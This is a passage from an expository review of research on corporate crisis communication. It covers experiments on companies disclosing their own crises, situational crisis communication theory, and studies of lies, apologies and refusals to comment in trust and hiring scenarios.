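In the AescuMed experiment, a drug company received far more orders for its free CD-ROM when it disclosed its own crisis than when others exposed it. The students were told nothing about the company's past. Fennis and Stroebe ran two further experiments in which participants learned about the company's record.

In the first of these, 71 students read a web page about a real paint and chemicals manufacturer that had supposedly spilled a large amount of chemical waste into the Rhine. Either the chief executive announced the spill at a press conference or an environmental group did. Older headlines on the same page gave the company a good record (satisfied shareholders, a prize for innovation) or a poor one (shareholder protests, lower profit forecasts, a dismissed chief executive).

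The other experiment, with 74 students, used the case of an insurance company that had rejected almost all its customers' claims, including justified ones. The news came either from the company's board or from the news outlet itself. The insurer had either the most satisfied customers in the market and an award for excellence, or the most dissatisfied customers and a warning from the financial regulator.

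Students in both experiments rated the company's trustworthiness from 1 to 5.

| Company and its record | Company confessed | Someone else exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Polluter, poor record | 2.83 | 2.31 |
| Polluter, good record | 2.77 | 2.78 |
| Insurer, poor record | 2.60 | 2.30 |
| Insurer, good record | 3.01 | 3.16 |

Confession helped only the companies with poor records. It raised the disreputable polluter to the level of the respectable one, but the disreputable insurer still scored well below the respectable one. The respectable insurer scored slightly lower after confessing, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

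Students in the insurance experiment also wrote down their thoughts while reading, and two coders counted the positive and negative ones. When someone else revealed the disreputable insurer's crisis, negative thoughts outnumbered positive ones by an average of 2.19, compared with 0.90 when the insurer revealed it itself. For the respectable insurer, the differences were 0.24 and zero.

Fennis and Stroebe attribute the pattern to surprise. People expect companies to say whatever serves their own interests, especially companies with a bad past, so a confession from such a company changes people's minds the most. A good reputation also protects a company from the suspicion that it was hiding something.

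Their trustworthiness score is a rather loose measure of honesty, though. It averages responses to eight statements, at least half of which concern matters such as expertise, innovation and the quality of the company's products or services. A company could score higher without seeming any more honest.

Fennis and Stroebe also conclude that the bad news did not damage the companies with good records, but their data don't establish this. Neither experiment had a group that read no bad news, and participants didn't rate the companies beforehand. The news may have hurt the companies with good records by about the same amount whether they announced it themselves or someone else exposed it.

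### What a late apology can do

When someone else exposes a company's crisis, a good response may still recover some of what the company lost by waiting. Claeys tested this with 137 Dutch-speaking Belgians aged 19 to 86, who read about fraud at an invented computer hardware company. Either the company or the public prosecutor revealed the fraud, and the company then either gave only the facts or also apologised.

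On a seven-point scale, the company's credibility was 3.29 if it confessed and gave only the facts, and 3.41 if it also apologised. When the prosecutor exposed it, its credibility was 2.58 if it gave only the facts, but an apology raised this to 3.41, the same score as when it confessed and apologised.

Claeys concludes that a company whose lawyers won't allow an apology can publish the facts early instead. The lawyers might well object to that too, since a published admission of fraud is useful evidence even without an apology. But her results also suggest that a company could say nothing and apologise if caught, which is a less welcome strategy.

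There are some reasons not to rely on this. The difference between the two patterns was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.056). About 23% of participants in the confession groups did not recognise that the company had disclosed the fraud itself, which probably made confession look less effective than it was. Apologies may also fail when people are angrier. *Exploring the effects of accepting responsibility and stealing thunder* describes accommodating responses as ineffective in extreme crises that provoke moral outrage.

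Showing emotion had the opposite pattern to apologising. Claeys, Cauberghe and Leysen (2013), in *Implications of Stealing Thunder for the Impact of Expressing Emotions*, had 168 participants read a statement in which the organisation's spokesperson either expressed sadness or used a rational tone. Sadness improved the organisation's reputation if it had disclosed the crisis itself, because people found it more sincere. If someone else had exposed the crisis, the tone made no difference.

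One possible explanation for both results is that apologizing means accepting responsibility, which a company that announces its own crisis has already done to some extent. Expressing sadness doesn't involve accepting responsibility, so it may help only a speaker whom people already believe. These experiments did not test this explanation.

### Whether confession weakens later attacks

After a company announces its own crisis, journalists and campaigners usually follow with their own stories about it. Claeys, Cauberghe and Pandelaere (2016), in *Is old news no news?*, used an eye-tracker to measure how much attention people paid to such a story. The figures below come from an earlier version of the paper in Claeys's dissertation.

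The first experiment presented 66 students with an invented company whose soap had burned customers after the company cut back on safety checks to save money. Half the students first read an article in which the company disclosed this, while the other half read an unrelated article. Later, all of them saw a screen with three articles, one of which was a consumer organisation's attack on the company. They had to scan all three and choose one to read properly.

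Students who had read the confession spent about 8 seconds on the main text of the attack, while the others spent about 22 seconds. Among the others, those who spent longer on the attack thought worse of the company (*r* = −0.62), but there was no such relationship among students who had read the confession (*r* = 0.02).

The researchers explain this by commodity theory, since a confession makes the news less scarce. But the students who skipped the attack had also already read the story. No group first read about the burns from a source other than the company, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a confession from that of repetition. A company that publishes first turns later reports into old news, but only because people have already learned the worst from its own announcement.

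Confession worked less well in the second experiment, which involved 86 students and a company that had sold contaminated vegetables. Some students read that the vegetables had gone to student restaurants and infected students in their own city, while others read that they had gone to homes for the elderly in the Netherlands. Confession reduced attention to the attack only among students who felt personally concerned, who spent 13 seconds on it after a confession and 25 seconds without one. Those with less at stake spent 17 seconds after a confession and 13 without one.

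When the company had not confessed, students who read for longer again tended to think worse of it, with correlations of −0.53 for the concerned students and −0.42 for the rest. After a confession, the correlations were −0.14 and −0.22. Claeys treats the two conditions as different because the first two correlations reached or nearly reached significance and the second two did not. But each group had only 18 to 25 students, so differences of this size could well be due to chance. The claim that confession makes later attacks less harmful therefore depends mostly on the soap experiment.

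### Does a good reputation help or hinder?

Fennis and Stroebe found that confession helps companies with poor reputations. *Should the shady steal thunder?* seems to report the opposite. In its experiment, confession led to more trust and a greater intention to buy for a company with a good reputation than for one with a bad reputation. Van Laar's master's thesis, *Organizations in control* (2015), used the same design, and its results also favoured companies with good reputations.

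| | Fennis and Stroebe | *Should the shady steal thunder?* | van Laar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 71 and 74 students | 273 Dutch participants | 321 people |
| Crisis | River pollution; rejected insurance claims | Product harm or moral harm | Product or moral crisis |
| Outcomes | Trustworthiness; thoughts about the company | Trust; intention to buy | Ability, benevolence, integrity, forgiveness; intention to buy |
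| Result on reputation | Confession beat exposure only for companies with poor records | Among companies that confessed, those with good reputations did better | Confession combined with a good reputation improved integrity, forgiveness and intention to buy |

Much of the conflict between these findings arises because the studies made different comparisons. Fennis and Stroebe compared a disreputable company that confessed with one that someone else exposed. The main reputation finding in *Should the shady steal thunder?* comes from comparing a respectable company with a disreputable one when both confessed, so it mostly shows that people prefer respectable companies.

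In the insurance experiment, among insurers that confessed, the respectable one was trusted more (3.01) than the disreputable one (2.60). But confessing raised trust only in the disreputable insurer, by 0.30.

Van Laar's thesis is harder to reconcile with Fennis and Stroebe. She found that confession improved all five outcomes on average. For three of them, the effect depended on reputation, apparently favouring respectable companies, but she did not find this dependence for ability or benevolence. Her thesis and *Should the shady steal thunder?* both come from the University of Twente and may share data, so they should not count as two independent results.

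Some of the remaining disagreement may come from how the studies defined "reputation". The polluter's poor record consisted mainly of financial trouble, which is weak evidence about whether the company tells the truth. Chance may also explain some of the disagreement, because the reputation findings of Fennis and Stroebe had *p*-values of 0.03 and 0.04 in groups of about 18 people. A repeat with more participants could easily produce a different result.

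A bad reputation may also have two opposing effects. A confession from a disreputable company is more surprising, which should earn it more credit, but people may be quicker to suspect a trick. Which effect is stronger would then depend on how much readers think about the company's motives.

*How to tell the crisis* (2025) examines companies that report their own violations of the law, such as breaches of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, a US law against bribing foreign officials. This case matters because governments encourage companies to report themselves. The effect of self-reporting depended on the company's history of social responsibility. In the analysis, this effect ran through how severe people thought the violation was and then how angry they felt. Their anger in turn affected their attitude to the company, how ethical they thought it was and whether they would invest in it.

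### When readers notice the motive

*Weathering the crisis* examined suspicion of the company's motives. In that experiment, confession helped only when participants were not explicitly aware that the company's message was meant to persuade them. This matches the mock trial in which confession stopped helping once the opposing lawyer told jurors it was a tactic.

The result is a problem for anyone who recommends confession as a way to protect a company's image, because the more companies confess for that reason, the more people will recognise the tactic. A company could try to convince people that it had another motive, for example by announcing the problem together with a recall that costs it money. The experiment did not test this approach, though it would fit the idea that confession earns trust because it looks like a sacrifice.

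People who felt attached to the brand responded better to its disclosure than people who did not, which suggests that loyal customers are less likely to look for a hidden motive. Van Nieuwpoort (2020), in *The effect of crisis type and crisis disclosure on corporate reputation*, similarly found that loyal consumers were more forgiving after a crisis. This loyalty helps a company only partly, because the people it most needs to convince often have no attachment to it.

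*Weathering the crisis* also reports that confession did not change how severe participants thought the crisis was. Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen had found that it did, and in the 2025 study perceived severity was the first step towards every outcome. Researchers therefore still disagree about whether confession changes what people think of the problem or only what they think of the company.

### Dangerous products and dishonest conduct

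The experiments also give conflicting results about which kinds of crisis are suited to self-disclosure. Hegner, Beldad and Hulzink (2018), in *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure and crisis type*, presented 180 Dutch participants with either a product-harm crisis or a moral-harm crisis. Hulzink's earlier thesis, *Crisis on board* (2015), has the same design but calls the two types performance-related and value-related. A faulty brake would be an example of the first type, and bribery of the second.

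Confession improved attitudes, trust and intention to buy overall. When Hegner and colleagues looked at the two types of crisis separately, however, confession preserved attitudes and trust only in the moral-harm crisis. In the product-harm crisis, it was no better than exposure by a third party.

*Should the shady steal thunder?* found that confessing worked better than being exposed in a product-harm crisis, and that the effect of confessing on trust and intention to buy depended on the type of crisis. The two papers came from the same university in the same year, so differences between countries or decades cannot explain the contradiction.

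Either result can be plausibly explained. Admitting to immoral conduct hurts a company more than admitting to a faulty part, so it may be more convincing evidence of honesty. But a warning about a dangerous product helps customers protect themselves, which shows goodwill as well as honesty. Van Laar's results fit the second explanation, because confession in a product crisis did especially well on benevolence and intention to buy. Since both explanations sound reasonable after the fact, neither helps much in predicting a new case.

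The other experiments don't settle the matter. Confession helped a company whose drug had a side effect and a disreputable insurer that cheated its customers, and it helped the fraudulent computer company if nobody apologised. The categories also overlap. The soap company sold a dangerous product because it had cut safety checks to save money, which is both a product failure and a moral one. A company that knowingly hides a danger in its product also has a moral-harm crisis, whatever the original fault was.

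Most participants in these experiments were Dutch or Belgian. In *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin analysed six pairs of real cases from Western and non-Western cultures and concluded that how confession works, and how strongly, may vary between cultures.

### How large the gap is

The effect sizes below are calculated from the group averages in Fennis and Stroebe and in Claeys. Those for ratings are approximate and assume groups of equal size. A positive number means that confession did better than exposure.

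| Comparison of confession with exposure | Approximate *r* |
|---|---|
| Drug company, orders for the CD-ROM | 0.48 |
| Polluter with a poor record, trustworthiness | 0.48 |
| Polluter with a good record, trustworthiness | 0.00 |
| Insurer with a poor record, trustworthiness | 0.28 |
| Insurer with a good record, trustworthiness | −0.18 |
| Computer company, facts only, credibility | 0.35 |
| Computer company, with an apology, credibility | 0.00 |

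The six ratings vary widely and average about 0.15, a small effect. That is lower than the roughly 0.25 for trustworthiness in the pooled experiments on politicians and doctors. The AescuMed result is the most favourable to confession and the only one that measured something people did, although ordering a free CD-ROM is a small commitment.

How likely exposure must be before confession is the better choice depends on how much a company loses from each, compared with successful silence. None of these experiments measured those losses, but we can estimate them under different assumptions. Suppose 70% of students would have ordered the CD-ROM if they had read nothing about headaches. Since 59% ordered it after a confession and 13% after exposure, confession reduced AescuMed's orders by 11 percentage points and exposure reduced them by 57. If the company cared only about orders, and delay did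 not matter, confession would be the better choice when the chance of exposure was above about 0.2. Even if every student would have ordered the CD-ROM, the threshold would be only 0.47.

The fraud experiment gives a much higher threshold. Suppose people would have rated the computer company's credibility at 5 if they had not known about the fraud. With the facts alone, confession lowered that rating by 1.71 points and exposure by 2.42, so confessing is better for the company's expected credibility when the chance of exposure is above about 0.71. If the company would apologise in either case, the two losses are equal, so confessing would not help its credibility even if it were certain that the prosecutor was about to expose it.

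## Past crises and prior reputation in tests of situational crisis communication theory

In the Belgian fraud experiment, an apology made up for the credibility that a company lost by waiting for someone else to expose the fraud. Situational crisis communication theory (SCCT), which the communication researcher Timothy Coombs began developing in 1995, is meant to predict when a company needs to apologise and when it can do less. According to the theory, the damage to an organisation's reputation depends mainly on how much people blame it for the crisis, so its response should match the level of blame.

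SCCT builds on attribution theory, a psychological theory of how people explain events. People look for causes, especially when something sudden and bad happens. Those who hold a company responsible get angry and may stop buying from it or criticise it to their friends, while those who don't may sympathise with it. According to Lee and Kim (2016), in *The buffering effect of industry-wide crisis history during crisis*, people blame an organisation most when the cause was internal, was something the organisation could have controlled, and seems likely to persist.

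### Choosing a response

In *Crisis Management and Communications*, Coombs sets out a procedure in which managers first classify the crisis by how much blame it is likely to bring.

- Victim crises bring very little blame. Examples are natural disasters, false rumours, violence by employees against colleagues, and tampering with a product by outsiders.
- Accidental crises bring some blame. Usually a piece of equipment or technology has failed and caused an accident or a defective product. Coombs also includes "challenges", where people claim that an organisation is behaving improperly.
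- Preventable crises bring the most blame. Human error has caused the accident or defect, or managers have put people at risk or broken the law, which Coombs calls "organizational misdeed".

Managers then look at past crises and prior reputation. If the organisation has had similar crises before, or has a reputation for treating people badly, they should respond as though the crisis were one level more serious.

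In every crisis with victims, the organisation should tell people how to protect themselves (through a recall notice, for example), express sympathy, and explain what it is doing to fix the problem. The table shows what the theory adds to this basic response.

| Crisis | Clean record | Similar past crises or a bad reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Nothing more | Excuse or justification |
| Accidental | Excuse or justification | Compensation or apology |
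| Preventable | Compensation or apology | Compensation or apology |

An excuse plays down the organisation's responsibility, for example by claiming that it couldn't have controlled what happened, while a justification plays down the harm. Coombs calls both "diminish" strategies, and he calls compensation and apology "rebuild" strategies. He reserves denial for rumours and challenges, and recommends compensation whenever victims suffer serious harm.

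The theory recommends apologising only for some crises. In experiments, a full apology for an accident protected an organisation's reputation no better than an excuse combined with the basic response, and apologies cost more. An apology can also backfire if people take it as a sign that the crisis is worse than they had thought.

### Where a hidden danger fits

The list of crisis types doesn't include concealment, but hiding a known danger fits best under organisational misdeed, in the preventable group, because managers who keep quiet choose to leave people at risk. It also has all three features that increase blame: the decision came from inside the company, managers could have decided otherwise, and they kept to it as long as they said nothing.

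Coombs mentions General Motors, whose managers knew about a faulty ignition switch but did not tell customers or the government. He argues that such silence makes people think an organisation doesn't care about their safety. Under the theory, a switch failure without warning would have counted as an accident, and the recommended response would have been an excuse. Once people learned that managers had known, the same fault called for compensation or an apology.

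Downplaying a risk also belongs in the preventable group if it left people exposed to the danger. Sincere but mistaken reassurance is harder to classify. The theory classifies a crisis by what the public believes caused it, so an official who honestly thought beef was safe could face as much blame as one who lied about it.

### A bad record hurts, but a good one may not help

In 2001, Coombs and Sherry Holladay tested the effect of prior reputation using a fictional truck manufacturer that had an industrial accident. Some participants read that the plant was a good employer and a major contributor to a local charity. Others read that it was a poor employer that gave nothing, and a third group read nothing about its past.

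A bad record made people blame the company more and think worse of it, while a good record protected it no more than having no record. Coombs and Holladay called this the "Velcro effect", because new bad news sticks to a company that already has a bad name. Jill Klein and Niraj Dawar found the same pattern in 2004 with a company that had sold a harmful product. Participants blamed the company more if it had behaved irresponsibly in the past, but its good works did not reduce the blame.

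These experiments described companies with good reputations as charitable or socially responsible. A reputation for being frank about past problems might protect a company more, since it is more relevant to whether people should believe the company now.

In 2004, Coombs found that past crises increased the threat to an organisation's reputation. He explains that a series of accidents suggests a continuing problem. But as Lee and Kim point out, he found no such effect in follow-up tests where the crisis was a product recall caused by a technical error. The advice to treat every repeated crisis as one level more serious therefore goes beyond the evidence.

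Lee and Kim's own experiment concerned an online retailer that had suffered a technical-error accident. They varied how often such crises had happened before, both at the retailer and across its industry. They expected both kinds of history to increase blame. Frequent crises at the retailer did make the damage worse, but frequent crises across the industry reduced it. If every online shop has the same trouble, people may see it as a hazard of the business. Because the retailer had a crisis in every version of the experiment, this doesn't mean that a firm without one gains from its rivals' scandals.

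Lee and Kim also found that a retailer's own history did more damage among people who were highly concerned about online privacy than among those who were not very concerned. They had expected the opposite, because they thought less concerned people would think less about the current crisis.

In *Unearthing the Facets of Crisis History in Crisis Communication*, Eaddy argues that researchers have treated crisis history too simply, and proposes a scale for measuring how salient past crises are to people. A yes-or-no measure of crisis history is limited partly because it treats a past accident and a past cover-up the same, though a cover-up gives people much more reason to doubt what the company says next.

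A company that announces every fault will have a longer public record of crises than one that hides them. If that record increases blame for the next crisis, disclosure does harm beyond the immediate loss of trust, and the company should include that harm in *S*, its loss from being the one to disclose the danger. The existing tests don't establish how large this added harm is, or whether credit for honesty would offset it.

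### Whether an excellent reputation acts as a shield

In 2006, Coombs and Holladay looked for conditions under which a good reputation does protect a company. They distinguished two ways this protection, which they called a halo effect, could work. The reputation might act as a shield, so that people keep their high opinion of the company despite the bad news. Or people might give the company the benefit of the doubt and blame it less.

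The researchers ran one study about Disney and another about Walmart, and reached similar conclusions in both. The Walmart study included only people who already liked the company. Participants read that merchandise had fallen from a shelf and injured several customers. One group read that an employee in the next aisle had knocked it down, another that the shelf's manufacturer had made a bad weld, and a third that investigators were still looking for the cause.

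Walmart's reputation was significantly worse when its employee was at fault than when the weld was, so in general a good reputation did not act as a shield. But among people who had rated Walmart 6 or 7 out of 7 beforehand, the cause made no significant difference to its reputation. Coombs and Holladay took this as evidence that an extremely good reputation does act as a shield. The evidence is fairly weak, because it comes from only some of the participants, and a real difference is easier to miss in a smaller group.

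People held Walmart as responsible for the accident when the cause was unknown as when they knew that an employee had caused it. Even Walmart's greatest admirers showed no sign of giving it the benefit of the doubt. In Jin and colleagues' laboratory game, by contrast, many people were too trusting when a sender withheld information. Walmart's customers may have been less trusting because they already knew that something had gone wrong. A company may therefore gain little from leaving the cause of a known accident unclear, even if it can still gain from hiding a danger that nobody suspects.

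Coombs concludes that a good reputation helps a company in a crisis mainly by giving it a higher starting point, rather than by reducing the damage. Suppose a crisis lowers any company's reputation by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. A company that starts at 6 ends at 4.5, while one that starts at 4 ends at 2.5. Studies that compare only the final scores will therefore make a good reputation look more protective than it is.

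### How much the right response is worth

The theory depends on a link between blame and reputation. In 2002, Coombs and Holladay tested this link across a range of crisis types and found support for it. They also used people's ratings of blame to sort the crises into the three groups.

In *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation*, Ma and Zhan (2016) pooled 35 investigations from 24 studies published between January 1990 and March 2015. The more people blamed an organisation, the worse they thought of it, with an average correlation of −0.54. Choosing the response that the theory recommends correlated much more weakly with reputation, at 0.23.

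The correlation between blame and reputation probably overstates how much blame damages a reputation. People who already dislike a company may blame it more readily, which would produce a correlation even if blame did no harm. Squaring the correlation shows that about 29% of the variation in reputation is associated with blame. For matched responses, the share is only about 5%.

Even so, a correlation of 0.23 could matter to a company. If equal numbers of people heard a matched and an unmatched response, and half of them overall thought well of the company, that would be about 62% of those who heard the matched response and 38% of those who heard the unmatched one. The correlation is also close to the rough estimate of the correlation between confession and trustworthiness in the pooled experiments on politicians and doctors.

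Ma and Zhan also found that the benefit of a matched response varied a good deal around the average, depending on the group of crises, the measure of reputation, the participants and the scenario. The scenario also affected the link between blame and reputation. A manager facing a new crisis can't be confident of getting the average benefit.

Coombs replied in the same journal issue with *Reflections on a meta-analysis*. He accepted that the theory has limits and wrote that the meta-analysis helps identify when the theory works and when "there are better options". The concession is reasonable, but it weakens the case for using the theory as a general procedure.

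SCCT has remained popular. Jiang, Kamarudin and colleagues (2024), in *The Relationship Between Crisis Response Strategies and Behavioral Intentions*, reviewed 33 studies from 2019 to 2024 and found that 20 used it. They report substantial support for a link between an organisation's response and people's intentions, such as to buy from it or recommend it. But they mainly sorted the responses into themes, so their review does not update Ma and Zhan's estimates, and intentions are only a rough guide to behaviour. A company's past record mattered in the 2025 experiment on self-reported legal violations, which is another reason to doubt that one response suits every company in the same type of crisis.

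### Denials that turn out to be false

An experiment that stops after the company's response can make denial look more effective than it is, because a court or an investigator may later find the company responsible. In *Debunking the myth of denial's effectiveness in crisis communication*, Coombs, Holladay and Claeys (2016) included a later finding of responsibility. They ran a pilot study and a main experiment about management misconduct.

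In the pilot, an organisation that denied responsibility but was later found responsible suffered more damage to its reputation and provoked more anger. The main experiment replicated this result and compared denial with silence and with what the researchers called positive action. When the organisation was guilty, positive action left it with a significantly better reputation than denial or silence.

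An invented example shows why a later finding of guilt matters. Suppose a company that denies an accusation has a reputation score of 5 if it is never found guilty, while a company that takes positive action scores 4 whatever happens later. Denial will look better in a study that ends before any finding of guilt. If such a finding would lower the denying company's score to 3, denial is better on average only when the chance of that finding is below one half. If the false denial makes people angrier and the score falls to 2, the chance must be below one third.

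This is the closest test in the SCCT literature of reassurance that events later contradict, but it differs from a hidden risk because people who learn that an organisation was responsible don't necessarily learn that it knew this when it denied responsibility. Proof that it knew, such as an internal memo, could make them even angrier.

In *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis reached a conclusion that is hard to reconcile with this. In their experiment on a company accused of corruption, denial restored more trust than an apology did, even when the evidence against the company was strong. The results may differ because strong evidence leaves much more room for doubt than an official finding does. An apology for corruption removes that doubt, because the company confirms that it was dishonest. The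 two studies also compared denial with different alternatives, so positive action might have done better than an apology in the corruption case.

Coombs gave stricter advice in an interview for Emerald Publishing's *Crisis communication*. He said that a company should deny responsibility only if it can show that it has no connection to the crisis and has done nothing wrong. While responsibility is unclear, he recommends avoiding both denial and apology. The company should recognise that it might be responsible, express sympathy and explain what it is doing to prevent a repeat. He thinks it will probably turn out to be partly to blame.

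### When the company knows more than the public

The advice to deny or diminish in low-blame crises is risky for a company that knows something the public doesn't. Suppose a phone catches fire and everyone assumes the battery failed unexpectedly, but the company's engineers had warned managers about it a year earlier. Based on what the public knows, the theory classifies the fire as an accident, and the company can say that it could not have controlled the fault. If the engineers' memo leaks, the crisis becomes a misdeed, and the company has to answer for its excuse as well.

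Managers can avoid this mistake by classifying the crisis as people would if they had seen the memo. The theory would then recommend compensation or an apology from the start. The same test applies when a company plans to say the harm is small.

Private knowledge also changes the estimated chance of a guilty finding in the invented example. An outside adviser who puts that chance at 20% would recommend denial, since it is below the threshold of one third. Managers who have read the memo might put it at 60%, which would make denial the worse choice. But if they are confident that the memo will never become public, denial may still be better for the company's reputation.

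The theory limits this calculation by putting people's safety before the company's reputation. In the Emerald interview, Coombs said managers must disclose any information related to safety, although they may withhold other facts for legal or other reasons. The phone company would have to warn its customers about the battery whatever it said about blame. This rule is clearest when people can act on the warning, by switching off a phone or throwing away contaminated food. It gives managers less guidance about a danger that is still uncertain, or one the public cannot avoid.

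## Experiments on discovered deception and on candid risk messages

When a company's cover-up comes to light, people learn about the danger and the deception together, so experiments on corporate crises can't show how much of the lost trust comes from each. Experiments with individuals can separate the two, because researchers can expose everyone to the same bad behaviour but add a lie for only some participants.

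### A lie before a loss

In *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006), 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds of a game with a partner in another room. In each round, the player started with $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. Players could also split the money equally, but they rarely did. Passed money tripled to $18, and the partner then decided how much to return. Compared with keeping the money, passing it gained the player $3 if the partner returned $9 and lost the player $6 if the partner returned nothing.

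The partner wasn't real. Every player saw the same behaviour, with nothing returned in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Players who kept their money learned what the partner would have returned.

Only the messages differed. Half the players received a handwritten note from their partner before the first round promising to return $12, and another before the second round saying that the partner really would return $12 this time. The other half learned that their partner had chosen not to write. Before the third round, each player in both halves received a promise to return $9 every time, an apology, both, or nothing.

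The table covers the players who received nothing before the third round. The percentages for rounds 1 to 6 are calculated from average earnings.

| | Partner had not lied | Partner had lied |
|---|---|---|
| Players who passed, rounds 1–2 | 45% | 71% |
| Players who passed, rounds 3–6 | 57% | 36% |
| Players who would pass in the long run (estimate) | 89% | 52% |
| Partner's earnings per round, rounds 1–2 | $8.30 | $12.92 |
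| Partner's earnings per round, rounds 3–6 | $5.20 | $3.31 |
| Partner's earnings per round in the long run (estimate) | $8.04 | $4.71 |

At first, the lies persuaded more players to pass. By the third round, trust in the partner was equally low in both groups. Once the partner began to behave well, players whose partner had never lied soon started passing again, but those whose partner had lied were much slower to do so. The gap between the groups was about 15 percentage points in round 4, 30 in round 5 and 36 in round 6.

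Lying was also profitable for a while. The lying partner earned $4.62 more per round for two rounds and then $1.89 less per round for four, so it was still $1.68 ahead after six rounds. At the estimated long-run rates, it would lose $3.33 in each further round and fall behind in the seventh. Someone who expected to leave the game early would have done better to lie, just as a firm that gives little weight to future profits has less reason to confess.

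A promise to behave better increased passing in the third round by 58 percentage points if the partner had not lied, but by only about 7 points if the partner had. The apology had no significant effect in either case. It may have been a poor apology, because it didn't explain the partner's behaviour, offer to repay anything or mention the lies.

After the game, players rated their partner's honesty, integrity and reliability, and how much they trusted it, on a seven-point scale. A partner that lied twice, then promised to return $9 and kept that promise five times, scored an average of 2.65. A partner that took the money twice and never sent a message scored 3.48.

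Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust "never fully recovers" after deception. This is too strong, because they extrapolated the long-run figures from four rounds with about 30 players in each group. The players with a lying partner also lost more money, since more of them had passed at the start, and the larger losses may explain some of their later distrust. But players who had passed and lost in the early rounds were generally more willing to pass later, perhaps only because they were more trusting people.

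The lies in this game were false promises about money, not false statements about a danger. The experiment shows that lying does more lasting damage than silence, but it did not test candour, because no partner warned a player that it would return nothing. Trust may also recover less outside the laboratory, because a customer who leaves a company rarely sees its later good behaviour.

### Mistakes and dishonesty

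A false statement may do lasting damage because of what it suggests about the speaker's integrity. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) argue that people give more weight to good performance when judging competence, but to bad behaviour when judging integrity. If a pianist plays a difficult piece well once, people conclude that she is able to play it, even if she makes mistakes the next time. If an accountant embezzles once, they conclude that he is dishonest, even if he handles money honestly the rest of the time.

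If this is right, an apology should work better for a mistake than for dishonesty. Admitting a mistake does little harm, and a promise to improve is believable, but later good behaviour can't easily disprove dishonesty once it has been admitted.

In the first of two experiments, 200 students watched a videotaped interview with an applicant for a senior accounting job. A former employer's staff said she had filed a tax return understating a client's income. Half the students heard that she had not known the tax rules well enough, and the rest heard that she had done it deliberately. The applicant either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

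The second experiment, with 444 students, added an official ruling that she was guilty or innocent. The table leaves out the versions in which she was ruled innocent. Both ratings run from 1 to 7.

| Accusation | Integrity if she apologised | Integrity if she denied it | Hiring if she apologised | Hiring if she denied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, no ruling | 5.32 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
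| Ignorance, found guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Deliberate, no ruling | 2.73 | 4.39 | 3.57 | 4.45 |
| Deliberate, found guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |

The second row is the most relevant to a company with a hidden defect. An applicant who made an honest mistake and admitted it scored 4.60 for integrity. If she denied the mistake and the ruling went against her, she scored 2.62, about the same as an applicant who had deliberately filed a false return.

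Students gave an applicant who had cheated a low integrity rating, and it was almost the same whether she had admitted the offence or lied about it. Kim and colleagues call it irrational to penalise liars so little more than people who admit their guilt, and suggest that managers give stronger incentives for honesty. But the students were much more willing to hire the applicant if she had admitted the offence.

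If the two experiments are comparable, these figures give a rough threshold for a guilty applicant who cares only about getting the job. After a deliberate offence, denial leaves her 0.88 points better off than admission if there is never a ruling, and 1.25 points worse off if a ruling goes against her, so admission is better when the chance of a ruling is above about 41%. After an honest mistake, admission is better with or without a ruling.

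Fuoli and colleagues note that these results conflict with the usual advice to companies, which favours apology. The results seem to extend to organisations in one respect. Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi, summarising earlier research, report that organisations lose more trust through moral failures than through performance failures, and that apologies repair trust less well after moral failures.

### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

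In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. He asked 103 students how 45 invented news events about a local nuclear power plant would affect their trust in its management. Bad news generally had a larger effect than good news. The good news that increased trust the most was that a board of local people had gained the legal power to monitor the plant and shut it down.

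Slovic gave several reasons for the asymmetry. An accident is a definite, visible event, while good management mostly means nothing happens. People tend to find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. Distrust can also sustain itself, because people avoid those they distrust and so miss experiences that might change their minds.

His comparison isn't a fair test, because an accident is a bigger event than a year of normal operation. A fair test would need good and bad news of equal importance, and there's no clear way to match them. In 2004 Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon found a similar imbalance in a British survey about genetically modified food, but the effect of the news also depended on what people already thought of the technology.

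The trust game provides a stronger challenge. When the partner had taken the money but had not lied, trust recovered quickly once the partner behaved well. The estimated long-run share of players who would pass was 89%, compared with the 45% who had passed in the first two rounds. Kim and colleagues' account also implies that the asymmetry should reverse for competence, because people give more weight to successes than to failures.

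Slovic's claim therefore seems too general. It fits dishonesty better than incompetence or mere selfishness. An organisation whose error caused harm may regain trust by performing well, but one that lied about the error will probably regain it more slowly.

### Refusing to answer

Many organisations with something to hide decline to comment rather than lie. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, tested this response in two laboratory studies with participants from two countries. They predicted that refusing to confirm or deny an accusation would combine the weaknesses of apology and denial. A denial might remove the suspicion of dishonesty, and an apology would signal that a person who made a mistake will improve, but declining to comment does neither. The results supported the prediction.

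Refusing to answer a question can look worse than making an embarrassing admission, even when nobody has made an accusation. John, Barasz and Norton (2016) ran seven experiments on this in *Hiding personal information reveals the worst*. In one, which Vedantam (2016) described on public radio, people chose between two possible dating partners. One declined to say whether they had ever hidden a sexually transmitted disease from a partner, and the other was much more open.

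In another experiment, people playing an employer preferred a job candidate who admitted using drugs to one who left the question blank, according to the magazine Discover. John and colleagues found that people judged "hiders" badly when the hiding was deliberate, because it made the hiders seem less trustworthy. The hiders did not foresee this reaction.

This finding can be consistent with the laboratory game in which receivers were too trusting of silence, because the two studies measured different things. Jin and colleagues tested whether people could work out how bad the missing information was, while John and colleagues looked at what people thought of the person who withheld it. Someone may dislike a company for refusing to answer and still underestimate the danger it is hiding.

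An employer who sees a blank next to a question about drug use knows exactly what to suspect, while a company's silence about an unknown defect gives people no such clue. Harvard Magazine's *The Company We Keep* also reports surprising differences between how withholding information harms individuals and how it harms businesses, so applying the results on dating and job applications directly to firms would be risky.

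### Misleading people with true statements

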